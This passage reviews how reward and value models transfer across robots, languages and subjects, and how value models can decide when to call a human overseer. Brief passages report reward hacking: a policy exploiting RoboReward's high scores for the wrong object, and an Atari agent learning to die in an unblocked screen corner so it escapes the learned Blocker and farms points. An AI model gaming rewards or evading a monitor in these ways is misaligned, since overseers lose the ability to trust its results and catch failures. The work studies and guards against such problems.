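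The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. On the researchers' own test set, training on progress alone gave a ranking score of 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

In one robot experiment, Robometer supplied both the reward and the signal to end an attempt, and a person only reset the scene. The success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

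RoboReward grades a robot's complete attempt at a task from 1 to 5. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained it on 45,000 scored examples. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created failures from these recordings by pairing a video with an instruction for something the robot had not done, or by cutting the video off early so that it deserved only partial credit. They also used real robot attempts that people had scored.

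An experiment on three simulated tasks led to the choice of a five-point grade. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no success score did much worse. Reward models with smaller errors also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On real robots, RoboReward led to higher success than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but lower success than rewards from people.

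*SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns an action-value function, Q, which takes the robot's planned movements as input along with its camera images. SeeQ uses this function to choose among eight short sequences of movements proposed by an existing policy. It first describes the current subtask in words, such as putting a hanger into a sleeve, then estimates how well each sequence would advance that subtask. Like THOR, SeeQ shortens the problem, but it adds no estimate of what happens after the subtask. Singh and colleagues point out that it may therefore choose a movement that packs one item while knocking over the next.

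The model first trained on about 40,000 recordings of 131 tasks, then on between 97 and 473 recordings of each target task. Average success across four tasks rose from 35.4% to 66.7%. On a shirt-hanging task, the unaided policy succeeded in 10 of 24 trials and SeeQ in 22. Without training on the earlier robot tasks, SeeQ succeeded in 8. But a smaller network trained only on the target task succeeded in 16, so the benefit of the earlier training was more modest when compared with that network.

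These models still need different kinds of human input:

| Model | Human input behind its training | Human input in its robot tests |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue | Demonstrations and instructions | Instructions, demonstrations for the policy, success labels and scene resets |
| Robometer | Demonstrations, instructions and records of which attempts failed | Instructions and scene resets for online learning |
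| RoboReward | Demonstrations, instructions and scores for some attempts | Instructions and scene resets for online learning |
| SeeQ | Demonstrations divided into named subtasks | Instructions and 97 to 473 recordings per task, divided into subtasks |

SeeQ needs data from the target task because its scores, like those of any Q-function, depend on what each movement does. The other three models take only video and an instruction, so they can score a new robot without data on how its controls work.

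### Testing the scores on real failures

The teams that built these models mostly ran their own evaluations. RRM-Bench-1K tests three of the four, all but SeeQ, on the same 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part. The benchmark checks both a model's final score and whether the score rises and falls at the right moments.

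The table shows results for the three models, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol, and a control whose only input is elapsed time. A "fall" is a one-second interval in which the robot lost progress.

| Evaluator | Ranking score (τa) | Complete attempts in its top tenth | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 0.898 |
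| Robometer | 0.473 | 100% | 26% | 18% | 0.832 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.390 | 90% | 44% | 16% | 0.522 |
| RoboReward | 0.314 | 93% | 4% | 21% | 0.807 |
| Elapsed time | 0 | – | 0% | – | 1.000 |

Final scores were useful for finding complete attempts. The tenth of attempts that each of the four models selected contained about twice as many complete ones as a random tenth, in which 47% would be complete. When choosing the most complete of several attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. It also ranked attempts better than every specialised robot model, which is a reason for a team to try a general model before training its own.

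Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. RoboReward's score stayed the same most of the time, partly because five grades are too coarse to show small changes. RynnValue detected more falls than the other models in the table, but about five in six of its predicted falls were false. When GPT-6.1 Sol predicted a fall, it was usually right, but it missed three quarters of the falls.

Some failures were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models responded to dropped objects far more often than to objects placed in the wrong location. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress when a robot released a product into the wrong basket. No specialised model detected more than half of the falls in progress that followed a wrong placement. When a robot undid something it had already achieved, Robometer detected 55% of the falls and RoboReward detected none, although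 these falls came from only seven attempts.

The last column shows why earlier tests could miss these problems. Value-order correlation, a common metric, measures whether a model's score rises steadily with time in successful videos. The elapsed-time control does not use the video and gets a perfect 1.000, but it cannot rank attempts or detect a single fall. A model can therefore have a high correlation even if it has learned little about the task. Robometer's training labels on demonstrations are based on elapsed time. When attempts suffered setbacks or ended incomplete, its scores followed time more closely than the real state of the task in 75% of cases.

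Camera position also caused errors. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared camera views of the same attempts that either showed the important events or partly hid them. RynnValue-8B's score for predicting rises and falls, which weights both equally, dropped from 0.570 when the events were visible to 0.441 when they were partly hidden. Always predicting a rise scores about 0.47 on the whole benchmark. Additional cameras helped models that had separate inputs for them.

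None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive event. The specialised models return a score whatever the camera shows, and the benchmark's instructions allowed the general-purpose models only two answers, better or worse. When comparing two frames from a view that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress in at least 55% of the intervals. This result covers only that format, and a general-purpose model might do better if it could answer "cannot tell".

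### Why RynnValue and Robometer change places

On the test set from Robometer's team, RynnValue scored 0.704 and Robometer scored 0.655. On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer scored 0.473, the smaller version of RynnValue scored 0.419, and the larger version scored 0.390.

RynnValue's lead on the earlier test comes from one of the six groups of attempts averaged in the total. On that group, from a Trossen robot, RynnValue scored a perfect 1.000 and Robometer scored 0.653. Over the other five groups, Robometer is slightly ahead, 0.656 to 0.645.

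RynnValue's lead over Robometer also depends on whether the connections between its predictions for different frames are blocked. They are blocked during training, but Huang and colleagues unblocked them for the reported result. With the connections blocked, RynnValue scored 0.646, just below Robometer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the earlier predictions may give the model useful context about the attempt. This may improve the ranking of final scores without making the individual predictions more accurate.

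The two tests may also have scored RynnValue differently. On the earlier test, an attempt received −100 if the model judged that the video did not match the instruction, which would push some failures to the bottom of the ranking. RRM-Bench-1K's description of the method mentions only the predicted time left. If RRM-Bench-1K left out the instruction check, RynnValue was at a disadvantage on that test.

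Time left and completion can also rank the same attempts differently. Suppose a task has three quick steps of 2 seconds each and one slow step of 20 seconds. A robot that has finished only the quick steps is 75% done by step count, with 20 seconds left. A robot that has finished only the slow step is 25% done, with 6 seconds left. RRM-Bench-1K ranks the first attempt higher, while a perfect predictor of time left would rank the second higher. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed, so the two results do not show which model is better at ranking attempts in general.

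The ranking is also weak evidence of which model makes the better shaping reward, because shaping depends on changes during an attempt. RynnValue detected more falls than Robometer but also raised more false alarms. A team choosing between them should test both on its own task.

### What each level of reliability permits

Filtering complete recordings is the least demanding use because it needs only a rough ranking and a mistake usually affects only one recording. The models in the table are already good enough for this on tasks like those in the benchmark.

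Filtering parts of a recording relies on the model's scores during an attempt, which are weaker. Huang and colleagues kept only the moments when RynnValue predicted progress over the next 50 steps, then trained one policy on all four of their tasks. Average success rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero. They suspect the camera images did not show whether the robot had a firm grip, so the filter discarded useful moments.

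Selecting the best of several finished attempts requires a finer ranking, which the strongest evaluators provide. Selecting the robot's next movement is harder. A model that takes only video as input can't choose between actions by itself, just as V couldn't in the corridor. Huang and colleagues therefore used a second model to generate four possible movements and a video of each predicted result, and RynnValue scored the videos. Success on two tasks rose from 27 to 32 of 40 trials, which could be chance. Choosing each movement took about 1.4 seconds, longer than the half second the movement lasted. The evidence for using SeeQ this way is stronger, with 64 successes in 96 trials compared with 34 without it, but SeeQ was first trained on the target task.

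To monitor a robot as it works, the scores must fall promptly when something goes wrong. RynnValue raised five false alarms for every real one, so an operator would soon lose patience with it. GPT-6.1 Sol's alarms were more reliable, but it had viewed the whole video, including frames that a live monitor would not have yet. When it compared only neighbouring frames, 33% of the falls it predicted were real, and it detected 36% of the real ones. Recognising that a whole attempt has failed is easier. On 100 attempts in new scenes, Robometer achieved an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. Reward-DAgger (2026) uses Robometer's scores to trigger requests for human help.

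Using a model as the full reward is the most demanding case, because training can exploit the model's mistakes. This approach worked in Robometer's online experiments, but a policy could learn to exploit errors such as RoboReward's high scores for the wrong object. In CriticHack (2026), training against a frozen reward raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures. The earlier test with 50 human comparisons is a sensible precaution, provided the pairs include wrong objects, wrong destinations and lost progress.

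Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no current model is reliable enough for shaping either. This conclusion is too strict when a person still judges success and the model only supplies a fixed potential, because errors in the potential can slow learning but do not change which policy is best. RynnValue's robot results came from this setup. Judging success adds little work, since somebody usually has to be there to reset the scene.

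## Reusing reward and value models for language models

Text tasks are more uniform than robot tasks, where a reward model has to handle new bodies, objects and camera angles. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whatever the language or subject, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text.

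Two writing tasks therefore have the same transition dynamics, so the largest term in the earlier bound on the difference between their values is zero. If each answer receives a single, undiscounted reward at the end, the tasks' optimal values differ by at most the largest difference between their rewards. The main risk is that the reward model scores prompts and answers inaccurately when they are unlike its training data.

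Tools and conversations weaken this advantage because other programs and people also add text. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when a search finds the right page and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Deciding to search has a value of 0.76 if the search engine finds the page 80% of the time, but 0.41 if it finds the page 30% of the time. A value function learned with the first engine would therefore overrate searching with the second. The same problem arises with different users, because the next message depends on who writes it. A reward model that scores the finished transcript is less affected by these changes, unless its labels contain assumptions about the old tools. The experiments below mostly concern single replies, where these problems don't arise.

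### Using a reward model in another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether human ratings of summaries in one language, such as English, can improve a model's summaries in another, such as Spanish. They trained reward models in six languages, each on between 7,679 and 14,031 human ratings, and used each one to improve summaries in all six. The language model had already learned from example summaries in the target language.

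One way to use the reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the highest-scoring of 64 summaries to an ordinary one, so 50% means no improvement.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained on that language | Reward model trained on English |
|---|---|---|
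| German | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The English reward model did better in all five languages than those languages' own reward models, without using any of their 40,508 ratings. It had learned from far more ratings than any of the others, which may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues suggest another reason, that a reward model may favour particular words in its own language, and a language model writing in that language can exploit this.

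Human judges preferred Spanish summaries from the model improved by reinforcement learning 65.9% of the time with the English reward model and 62.7% with the Spanish one. With about 250 judgments each, the margin of error is six points, so the two are roughly equal. On Spanish dialogue, the English reward model achieved only 52.0%, compared with 56.4% for the Spanish one. Some source languages also worked badly. For example, the AI judge preferred English summaries chosen by the Russian reward model only 46.5% of the time, which is worse than not using a reward model. Neither the similarity of two languages nor the amount of training text predicted which pairs would work.

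An alternative is to translate the labelled comparisons and train a reward model in each language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this by machine-translating 86,000 English comparisons into four languages. The English reward model was more accurate on average than the translated-data models in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points, but it was 11 to 14 points less accurate on Chinese chat. Translation was therefore usually not worthwhile. Because both approaches start from the same English labels, the experiment doesn't show how either compares with using labels from native speakers.

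More recent work applies the idea to languages with much less text online. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt, then scored the answers with a reward model trained on English-only preference labels. They paired the highest-scoring answer with one about two standard deviations below the mean score. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

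With no labels in the target languages, both trained models beat their original versions in all seven main languages, according to one AI judge. Win rates were 54% to 58% for the larger model and 56% to 66% for the smaller one. The larger model also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Gains were smaller with a second AI judge, and the smaller model's win rates in Danish and English were slightly below 50%. All the languages use the Latin script, and no human judges took part. The experiment did not test whether training on target-language labels would improve the results further.

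### Scores that shift between languages

*CroCo* relies mainly on the order in which the reward model ranks answers. Other uses depend on the scores themselves, which transfer less well. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI evaluators the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The evaluators tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English, French or Italian.

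Software that accepts every answer above a fixed score can treat languages differently. One reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. A filter that used its scores with a single threshold for all languages accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one case, a reply that accepted the premise of a loaded question scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter blocked only the English version.

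Preference labels don't fix the zero point of a reward model's score, and here the zero point also changes with the language. Ranking answers within one language avoids the problem. Setting a separate threshold for each language helps, but it can fail on mixed text. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The lower English threshold then applied to those prompts, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%. In reinforcement learning, a model might raise its score by changing language instead of improving its answer.

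### Adding a few labels in the new language

In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) applied MAML, the method Hejna and Sadigh used for robots, to few-shot transfer between languages, treating each language as a task. One version pretrains a reward model, and the other pretrains the language model with DPO. The table shows the DPO version's win rates against the original model, using a small language model with 270 million parameters.

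| Target language | MAML, 4,000 labels | Ordinary training on several languages, 4,000 labels | No other languages, 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.6% | 65.7% | 54.0% |
| Catalan | 72.0% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| Romanian | 87.0% | 84.5% | 75.3% |

Adding data from other languages gave better results with 90% fewer target-language labels, even though those languages supplied fewer than 20,000 comparisons. Most of the benefit came from the added data itself, since ordinary training on it did nearly as well as MAML. These results probably overstate the advantage of both methods. In French, the model trained without other languages did slightly worse with 40,000 labels than with 4,000, which suggests that its training was not well tuned.

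MAML saved fewer labels on a model with 7.1 billion parameters. With 8,000 labels, it came within about two points of DPO with 40,000 labels in all three languages. With 40,000 labels, ordinary multilingual training overtook MAML. All these comparisons used a reward model to pick the winner, so they do not show whether people would notice the difference.

### Moving to a new subject

Transferring a reward model to a new subject may be harder than transferring it to a new language, because a new subject can change what counts as a good answer. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) tests both kinds of transfer with one method. The reward model learns preferences from labelled source text, while a second part of the network measures how much the internal representations of source and target text differ. Training reduces that difference, which requires target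 text but no target labels.

When the method transferred from English Reddit answers to the same kind of answer in Korean, Thai or Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% without labels in the target language. Training on 13,000 to 20,000 labelled pairs in the target language per test gave 65.9%. The method worked much less well when transferring from short fragments of arguments to whole student essays. Grades for fragments contain little information about how the parts of an essay fit together. The rank correlation with human grades rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on graded essays.

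Another approach is to pretrain a general reward model and adapt it with a few labels from the new task. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first trained a language model to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. They then trained it on general comparisons to say which of two answers is better. With 3,000 further labels on summaries, it agreed with human preferences 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 summary labels. If a person needs a minute to compare two summaries, avoiding the other 89,000 labels saves almost 1,500 hours of work. This estimate doesn't account for the 400,000 general comparisons used in the earlier training.

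A separate test measured the effect of pretraining on unlabelled answers, using 5,000 labels on summaries for every version. Accuracy was 56.5% without pretraining. With pretraining, it rose to 67.4% when none of the unlabelled answers were summaries, 71.6% when some were, and 74.7% when all were. Collecting unlabelled examples of the new task is therefore worthwhile even when nobody has time to compare them.

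Accuracy on the source data was a poor guide to transfer. A conventional reward model, which gives each answer a score, reached 69.3% on new comparisons from its own dataset, while a pairwise model, which picks the better of two answers, reached 66.8%. On RewardBench, a benchmark from outside the training data, the pairwise model did better, with 80.0% against 74.1%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) sets out a stricter version of this test, in which the model is trained on one subject and no examples from the target subject are allowed at any stage.

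### Learning from forum votes

Votes on internet forums are also human judgments, which people have already made for other reasons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) pretrained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. It then fine-tuned them on three ordinary preference datasets. The table shows the largest model's accuracy without and with the forum votes, corrected for answer length and formatting.

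| Test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maths answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| People's choices between chatbots | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Less harmful answers | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

On the first three tests, 7,000 labels with forum votes beat 100,000 labels without them. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the votes may not explain the whole difference. The votes helped most with questions that have a correct answer. They slightly reduced accuracy on harmful answers when combined with either of the larger datasets, perhaps because technical forums contain few examples of what to refuse.

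Some preferences carried over surprisingly well. In a smaller experiment, a reward model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted people's choices between chatbots 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained on all the Stack Exchange forums.

Merging needs even fewer labels because it can add knowledge of a subject to a reward model without any new comparisons. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model already trained on a subject such as maths or programming, typically with example answers. The simplest form of merging averages the two models' weights. This works only if the models have the same structure, and usually only if they started from the same base model. Merging cannot add preferences that neither original model contains, such as whether a hospital wants brief or detailed notes.

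### Guiding one language model with another's values

For text, a value function scores an unfinished answer. V alone could not choose a button in the corridor, but here software can add each candidate token and look up V for the result. If the aim is a high reward without moving too far from the original language model, the best probability for each token is proportional to

original probability × exp( value / β )

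where β controls how closely the text stays to what the model would have written anyway. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are 0.4 and 0.8. With β = 0.25, the new probabilities are 0.32 and 0.68. The model's weights do not change, so the same value function can steer any model that uses the same tokens.

The values still depend on which model finishes the answer. A promising first step in a proof may have a value of 0.8 if a strong model continues from it and 0.2 if a weak one does. Values learned from a model before it is improved can therefore steer it away from good first steps that it usually fails to follow up well. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) avoids this by using a second language model already trained to give good answers. The second model completes the answer from each candidate token, and a reward model scores the result. If the second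 model was trained on a different reward, the method corrects for the difference.

Compared with Controlled Decoding, an earlier method, this method raised the average reward by up to 1.45 times, and GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good in up to 67% of comparisons. Neither method needs new labels if a reward model for the target already exists, so the gain was in quality. Completing every candidate also takes a lot of computation. For a 200-token answer with ten candidates at each step, the second model would generate about 200,000 tokens. A learned value function avoids this computation, but it then matters again which model's answers the function learned from.

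### One value model for many language models

A language model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so an ordinary value function needs constant retraining. *V₀* (2026) introduces a value model that works for many language models without retraining. *V₀.₅* (2026) explains that the value model represents each language model by a record, which lists prompts and the language model's result on each. The value model predicts the chance of success on a new prompt by comparing that prompt with those in the record. As the language model improves, only the record needs updating.

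The value model predicts the success of the whole answer before the language model writes the first token, so the prediction can't guide the writing token by token, but it can serve as a baseline. After the language model answers a prompt, training subtracts the predicted success from the actual result to estimate the advantage. GRPO, a common algorithm, instead generates several answers and subtracts their average result from each one. If the language model succeeds half the time, the average of four results has a standard error of 0.25, and halving that error takes 16 answers. *V₀.₅* uses the value model's prediction as a starting estimate when only a few answers are available, and its training updates were smaller and steadier than GRPO's.

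A transferred value function can be inaccurate and still be useful as a baseline. Training subtracts the same number from the reward of every answer to a prompt, so an error adds noise but does not favour one answer over another. The baseline reduces the number of answers the model must generate, but it does not reduce human labelling when a program or reward model checks the answers, as is usual.

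### Whether benchmarks predict results after training

Benchmark accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is a poor predictor of how well the resulting language model will perform. Teams will probably still look at it when choosing a reward model to reuse. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the ranking of source languages by reward-model accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by final results, with a rank correlation of 0.1.

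*RewardBench 2* (2025) found something similar in English. The eight reward models in its strongest group ranged in accuracy from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best result. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preferences that differ between users. Its rank correlation with results after reinforcement learning was 0.37, which is weak but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of the two alternatives it examined.

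One explanation is that, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, a reward model scores only what the current language model writes during training, which may look nothing like the benchmark's examples. Another explanation is that a reward model can choose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer answer. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices and gave credit only when both the choice and the explanation were sound. On one benchmark, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with results after training, while plain accuracy predicted them poorly.

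For language models, the earlier test with 50 human comparisons should therefore use pairs of answers written by the model about to be trained, in the target language and on the target subject. Some pairs should set a short, correct answer against a long, polished one with a mistake. If the reward model will also filter answers by score, people should mark individual answers as acceptable or not in a second part of the test, and the team should check the score threshold separately in each language.

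## Deciding when to call on a person during training

A robot that learns by trial and error may need someone to take over when it gets stuck or is about to break something. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, so a person usually watches the whole run and can spend more time watching than correcting. Software could reduce this work by using a value function from an earlier task to call the person only when the predicted value is low, keeps falling or is too uncertain to trust.

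### When a call is worth its cost

Missed failures and needless calls both cost time. Let p be the chance that an attempt will fail without help, F the cost of a failure, C the cost of a call, and h the share of failures that a call prevents. A call saves phF on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (hF)

Suppose a failure wastes five minutes because someone has to reset the scene, and a call takes one minute, including the time the person needs to switch attention. If the person can always rescue the attempt, h is 1 and the software should call when the risk of failure is above 1/5, or 20%. If a failure wastes an hour because it breaks a part, the threshold drops below 2%.

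Now suppose the value function sorts 100 attempts into three groups when each is half finished.

| Group | Attempts | Chance of failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| In trouble | 10 | 80% | 8 |

If each failure takes five minutes, never calling takes 87.5 minutes in total and calling every time takes 100. A 20% threshold results in 30 calls and leaves 3.5 failures, or 47.5 minutes in total. A 50% threshold results in only 10 calls but leaves 9.5 failures, or 57.5 minutes in total. The 20% threshold takes the least time of the four options, and 16 of its 30 calls are false alarms, made for attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

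A value function from an earlier task may rank attempts correctly but give the wrong probabilities of success. A robot that is still learning may fail where the expert whose behavior the values were learned from would succeed. Discounting also lowers values below the probability of success. With γ = 0.99, an attempt that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a value of only 0.37.

If the old values put the doubtful group's risk at 10%, the software will not call a person for those attempts, and the total rises to 57.5 minutes. One remedy is to let the robot finish some doubtful attempts alone and count the failures. Ten such attempts would require about 15 minutes of resets, whereas calling a person for them would take 10 minutes. Another remedy is to ignore the probabilities and call a person for a fixed share of attempts, starting with the riskiest.

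A low value can be harmless, because a robot often passes through awkward positions while it aligns or regrasps an object. A value that stays flat or keeps falling is better evidence of trouble. In an unfamiliar state, the value may be meaningless, so the software needs a separate measure of uncertainty. Disagreement between several models can provide one, as it did for choosing which clips a person should compare.

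### Imitating a human overseer

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to automate oversight. A person watched an agent play three Atari games for about four hours and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. The agent received a penalty when it was blocked. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, even if it also blocked some safe actions.

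The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned that it could die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked, which let it replay an easy level for more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

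In Pong, the same Blocker also worked for agents with different learning algorithms, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The Blocker therefore transferred between agents, but Saunders and colleagues did not test it on another game.

Their estimate of the labour involved also matters for transfer. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from:

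0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Training a new safety model can therefore be much harder if a team transfers a competent policy to a new task without the old safety model.

### Estimating risk

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) transfers a safety model between tasks. The model, called a safety critic, is an action-value function in which the only "reward" is failure, so it estimates the discounted chance that an action will eventually lead to a fall or a dropped object. The agent learns the critic on a source task where failures are acceptable. On the target task, it rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. This can work when the goal changes, because the same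 events still count as failures.

All the tests were in simulation. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. With this method, it fell in about 5% of attempts during further training. With ordinary soft actor-critic, it fell about three times as often. The method also worked when the researchers increased the friction of the robot's feet. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube further than before, it dropped the cube less often with this method than with any other, but it performed the task better with ordinary soft actor-critic.

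A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious. In a navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 5% walked around two lava pits, and one with a threshold of 20% took the narrow bridge between them. The method's safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact and that the source task covered every state and action the agent encounters later, which is unlikely when the dynamics change.

A program detected the failures, so the experiment reduced falls rather than human labeling. On a real robot, fewer falls would probably mean fewer resets. If every action looks too risky, the agent picks the least risky one, which usually steadies the robot but earns little reward. That would be a sensible time to call a person, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this.

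*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a robot to imitate a person, and either novelty or estimated risk can trigger a request for help. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree about the next action. It defines risk as 1 − Q, where Q estimates the discounted chance that the robot will finish the task.

The user sets a target call rate, such as 10% of the time, and the software sets each threshold so that 10% of previously visited states exceed it. This avoids having to convert values into probabilities. Because either signal can trigger a call, the two together may flag up to 20% of those states.

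The robot takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed actions are close to the person's. This stricter rule makes interventions longer but less frequent. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

number of interventions × (steps lost in switching + steps of human control)

If switching to a person and back adds 20 steps to each intervention, three interventions of 10 steps each have a burden of 90 steps, and one of 30 steps has a burden of 50. In a study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. The risk estimate came from the robots' own task, so none of these gains came from transfer between tasks.

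### Tracking progress with UniIntervene

In HIL-SERL, a 2025 method that many robotics teams use as a baseline, an operator watches a robot learn and steers it with a hand controller when it goes wrong. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most of these interventions deal with attempts that are safe but making no progress. Their system detects such attempts with a value model and tries to correct them before a person has to.

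The value model learns from recorded successes and failures, then stays frozen. Its labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful recording and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. During training, software calculates the recent shortfall in progress:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

Here V is the current value, ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and the sum covers the last eight steps. A network estimates R, and recovery begins when the estimate reaches zero. Under this formula, the robot needs help when its value has been rising by less than 0.005 per step on average, with recent steps counting most. In a successful 95-step towel fold, the value rises by about 0.011 per step, so the threshold is roughly half that rate.

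If the value has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, R is about 0.6 × 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.017 and recovery begins. If the value rose by 0.02 on each of seven steps and then fell by 0.03, R is negative and the robot continues. The researchers also train the trigger on examples of declines, plateaus and sudden drops, so it may not follow the formula exactly.

The software recovers by searching a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that later improved. A second policy then steers the robot towards the better state. A person can still take over if the situation is unsafe or unfamiliar.

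The tests used a UR7e robot arm on five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations per task succeeded 54% of the time. HIL-SERL succeeded 81% of the time, with a person controlling 34.3% of the training steps. A method that predicts failures reached 77% with a person controlling 24.6% of the steps, and UniIntervene reached 88% with 14.6%. Each average covers 100 trials, so UniIntervene's seven-point lead over HIL-SERL could be due to chance. The reduction in human control is stronger evidence for UniIntervene because it appeared on all five tasks.

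When Deng and colleagues removed the trend calculation on two of the tasks, the human share rose from 11.1% to 16.9% and success fell from 95% to 85%. They validated the value model on recordings of the tasks it would monitor and built a separate recovery memory for each task. The experiments therefore show that a value model can replace some human takeovers, but they don't show that it could do so on a new task.

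### One demonstration and fixed rules

A robot can sometimes be trained without a value model to monitor it. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration and a few geometric rules. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, software guides it back. If the arm makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while near the object, software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These corrections stop permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of them.

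The researchers tested it on six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer, with the objects in fixed positions. It succeeded in all 50 trials of each task. Training took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL, which used 20 demonstrations per task and an operator. Nobody had to steer the robot, but people still labelled successes by hand and chose two recovery points on each demonstration.

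The rules depend only on the arm's position. In a later test by another team, the gripper closed without catching a ring, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper along the rest of the path. A value model that uses camera images could in principle detect the missing ring. But for a task with one usual way of getting stuck, giving one demonstration may take less work than transferring and checking an old value function.

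### Learning which kind of help to use

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides that later test. Its system drops the frozen value model and learns during training which of three controllers to use next. The robot's own policy can continue, a correction can steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or a program written for the task can carry out steps such as reopening the gripper and trying again. The system learns a value for each choice and picks the highest. Using either form of help incurs a penalty, which the system balances against the reward the help brings, much as the rule above does.

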